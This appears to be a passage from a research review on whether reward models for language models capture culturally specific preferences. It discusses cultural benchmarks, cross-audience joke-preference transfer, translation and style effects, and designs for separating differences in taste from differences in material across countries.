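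These scores are hard to interpret as values because they depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose 90% of one group chooses answer A, while another group divides evenly between A and B. If a model favours A by 0.2 units of reward, the logistic rule gives A 55%, which is closer to the divided group. Multiplying every reward by ten raises this to 88%, which is closer to the first group, although the model still prefers the same answer. A group could therefore get a good score from many models because its members disagree with each other, not because the models share its opinions. Yang's study also starts from finished models without tracing each one to a known population of raters, so it doesn't test whether one population's preferences predict another's.

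Oh and colleagues used a similar comparison to test their adapted OpenAssistant models on international survey questions. Average similarity to each country's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7, where 100 means identical. It rose by about 9 points for Chile, Mexico and Canada and fell slightly for Australia. This is encouraging because answering survey questions is a different task from rating chatbots. But they ran this test only in countries where their method had already done well, and the similar gains in three countries could come from a change in the size of the rewards. Scoring Chile's model against Mexico's survey answers would show whether it had learned anything specific to Chile.

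### Knowing a culture and sharing its preferences

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with 8,576 items about ten cultures, each in its own language. The items cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. A reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A general language model acting as a judge scored highest, at 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model scored 73.0%. The models did best on safety and worst on values.

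The researchers generated the correct answers by giving strong language models reference material about the right culture, and the wrong answers by giving them mismatched material, instead of using each population's choices. Three people then checked a sample of 200 items per culture. The benchmark therefore measures whether a reward model recognises a description of a culture. A model could do well on Japanese values and still predict poorly which answers Japanese users would choose, especially where those users disagree with each other.

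Scores for different cultures are also hard to compare. The top model scored 79.8% on the Thai items and 71.5% on the English ones. The English items may be harder, since the model is probably not more accurate about Thai culture than about English-speaking cultures.

In the most useful experiment for interpreting rewards, Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed one feature of an answer at a time, using 100 items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. In one version they replaced the central cultural idea, and in others they only removed the name of the culture, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The rewards of the best models changed most when the idea changed. The rewards of weaker models depended more on wording and language, so a poor score in a new country may be weak evidence about the values those models learned.

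*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models for 19 cultures on scores from an AI judge instead of human raters. In one check, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The trained models were better than much larger general reward models at picking culturally appropriate answers. But since the training labels came from one AI judge, this can't show that one population's choices predict another's.

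### When the material changes with the audience

A study of jokes comes closer to a full test of transfer. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used three sets of human judgements: votes on Reddit jokes, ratings by hired assessors of human-written and computer-generated jokes, and visitors' choices between computer-generated one-liners on the website Humor Arena. They described jokes by 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. A language model compared the two jokes in each pair on every feature, and a regression found the feature weights that best predicted people's choices. A researcher can read these weights, unlike those of an ordinary reward model.

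A separate model was trained on each of the three sets and tested on all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on hired assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Hired assessors | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

When tested on the other group's judgements, each model did worse than that group's own model by almost the same margin. On Reddit, the assessors' model scored 72%, 11 points below the Reddit model's 83%. On the assessors' judgements, the Reddit model scored 52%, 12 points below the assessors' model's 64%. The assessors' model scored higher on Reddit than on the assessors themselves because the Reddit pairs are easier to predict, perhaps since votes average over many readers. Its higher score there doesn't show that the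 assessors' taste includes Reddit's but not the reverse.

The table still can't show how much of each loss comes from differences in taste, because the three audiences also judged different jokes and gave their opinions in different ways. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that some features, such as a clear punchline, mattered in all three sets, while others seemed specific to one community. But a set can show that a feature matters only if its jokes differ on that feature. If every Humor Arena joke had the same small amount of wordplay, the fitted weight on wordplay would be small even if the visitors loved it.

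Changing the text while keeping the human judgements shows how much a change of material can matter by itself. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) took Reddit users' preferences between answers to questions about law, science and other topics, and translated the questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A model trained on the English text predicted 62% of the preferences for the translated pairs, while a model trained on translations predicted 66%. Differences in taste could not have caused this 4-point gap, because both models learned from the same kind of English-speaking Reddit users.

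Style had a similar effect within English. A model trained on formal rewrites of the posts predicted 67% of preferences between the original, messier posts, compared with 73% for a model trained on the originals. If Chileans write to chatbots more formally than Canadians do, a model trained on Canadians' preferences could be less accurate in Chile for that reason alone.

Wu and Choudhury also found a way to recover the accuracy lost to translation. They trained a model on English preferences while adjusting its internal representation until English and translated text were hard to tell apart. The model reached 66% accuracy without training on any preferences about translated answers. If a drop in accuracy between two countries remained after such a correction, a difference in taste would be a more plausible explanation.

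### The same questions for both groups

The clearest way to separate differences in people's taste from differences in the answers they judge is to have people in two countries judge the same answers. A researcher trains one model on each country's choices and tests both models on new people from both countries, which gives four results.

Suppose 70% of people in country A prefer the same answer to each question. People in country B are more divided, with 60% on the majority side, and on one question in five their majority prefers the answer that A's majority rejects. Models that have learned each country's majority preferences perfectly would score as follows:

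| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 70% | 56% |
| Trained on B | 62% | 60% |

The accuracy of A's model falls by 14 points when it moves to B. But ten of those points arise because people in B agree less with each other, and even B's own model is right only 60% of the time. The other four come from the questions on which the majorities differ. The advantage of training on the right country, averaged over both tests, is

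$$\frac{(P_{AA} - P_{BA}) + (P_{BB} - P_{AB})}{2} = \frac{(70 - 62) + (60 - 56)}{2} = 6 \text{ points}$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the accuracy of a model trained on A and tested on B. The same formula gives 11.5 points for Reddit and the hired assessors, but there the figure mixes taste with jokes. (The separate predictors that Haim and colleagues built for negotiators in Lebanon and the United States could fill in only two of the four cells.)

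Agreement within each country limits how accurately a model can predict choices there. In B, two people chosen at random prefer the same answer $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, and no model given only the country can predict more than 60% of choices. In A, the figures are 58% and 70%. A researcher who doesn't know this limit can't tell whether an accuracy of 62%, similar to those for the seven PRISM countries, is poor or almost perfect.

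*CARE* (2025) reports high agreement of this kind for Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers judging answers about their own cultures. But its annotators were mostly international students, who may agree with each other more than their compatriots do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated observations separate lasting disagreement from changes of mind, so some raters should also judge the same pair twice.

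If the countries speak different languages, the researcher can train a third model on A's choices with the answers translated into B's language, as Wu and Choudhury did with Reddit. If this model predicts B's choices as well as B's own model does, language explains the original gap.

PRISM does not suit this design, because its participants wrote their own prompts and only one person judged each set of answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) warns that the many differences between conversations make controlled comparisons hard. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) nevertheless describes a small crossed test on this data, in which researchers inferred written principles from the choices of two groups and tested each set on both. One group seemed to prefer concise answers, while the principles for the other often favoured more detail. But the researchers had only 30 pairs for one group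 and 80 for the other. They had also selected pairs in which the first group preferred a particular language model, and pairs in which the second group rejected a different one. The principles may therefore reflect how those two models write more than what the groups value.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that most closely matches the design. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, professionally translated where needed, and chose the best of four answers. For most prompts, two of the answers leaned towards opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and a third was balanced. Because so many people judged the same material, a researcher could train a model for each country and test it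 on all five. The paper mainly uses the survey to compare people with 21 language models, whose English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Their work also shows that differences in people's preferences can go undetected when the answers they choose between are too similar. Among four ordinary answers from one language model, at least one leaned traditional for only 15% of prompts on average. When they asked the model for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Reward models and chatbots can't learn a preference if none of the available answers reflects it. In their experiments, training on ordinary answers hardly moved language models towards a chosen value, while models trained on the diverse answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. If people in two countries choose only among secular answers, a preference model fitted to one country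 may predict choices in the other very well even if the two disagree strongly about religion.

### Variation between and within countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries. Most people's average choices were near the balanced answer, but many people in each country clearly favoured traditional answers and many others clearly favoured secular ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes choices as "driven somewhat by group affiliation and somewhat by idiosyncratic variance". Neither statement gives the share of variation that lies between countries.

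A result from Agarwal and colleagues seems to suggest that the share is large. They trained a program to predict people's countries from their answers to a long survey about values, using 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The program was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Many small differences between countries can identify a person's country even if each one is a poor guide to what that person prefers. Suppose 60% of people in one country answer yes to each of 100 questions, and 40% do in another. Country explains only 4% of the variance in any one answer, and guessing a person's country from a single answer would be right 60% of the time. Counting the yeses across all 100 answers would identify the country about 98% of the time, if each person's answers are independent. A country-specific reward model has the opposite task of predicting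 one choice from the country, so in this example it would be right only 60% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also turned survey answers into about 500,000 synthetic preferences, by having language models write a scenario and two opposing replies to match each respondent's answers. They then trained a separate chatbot on these preferences for each of the five countries. Each chatbot's answers moved closer to its country's profile in a different survey, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new answers more typical of their country's values. However, these raters did not say which answers they preferred themselves, and someone can recognise a typical national view without sharing it.

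Zhang, Milli and colleagues have also released a separate set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, which would allow a more direct measurement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant made 67 comparisons. A researcher could compare how well a person's country and their own earlier choices predict their later choices. If the earlier choices predict much better, that would favour grouping people by latent type instead of nationality.
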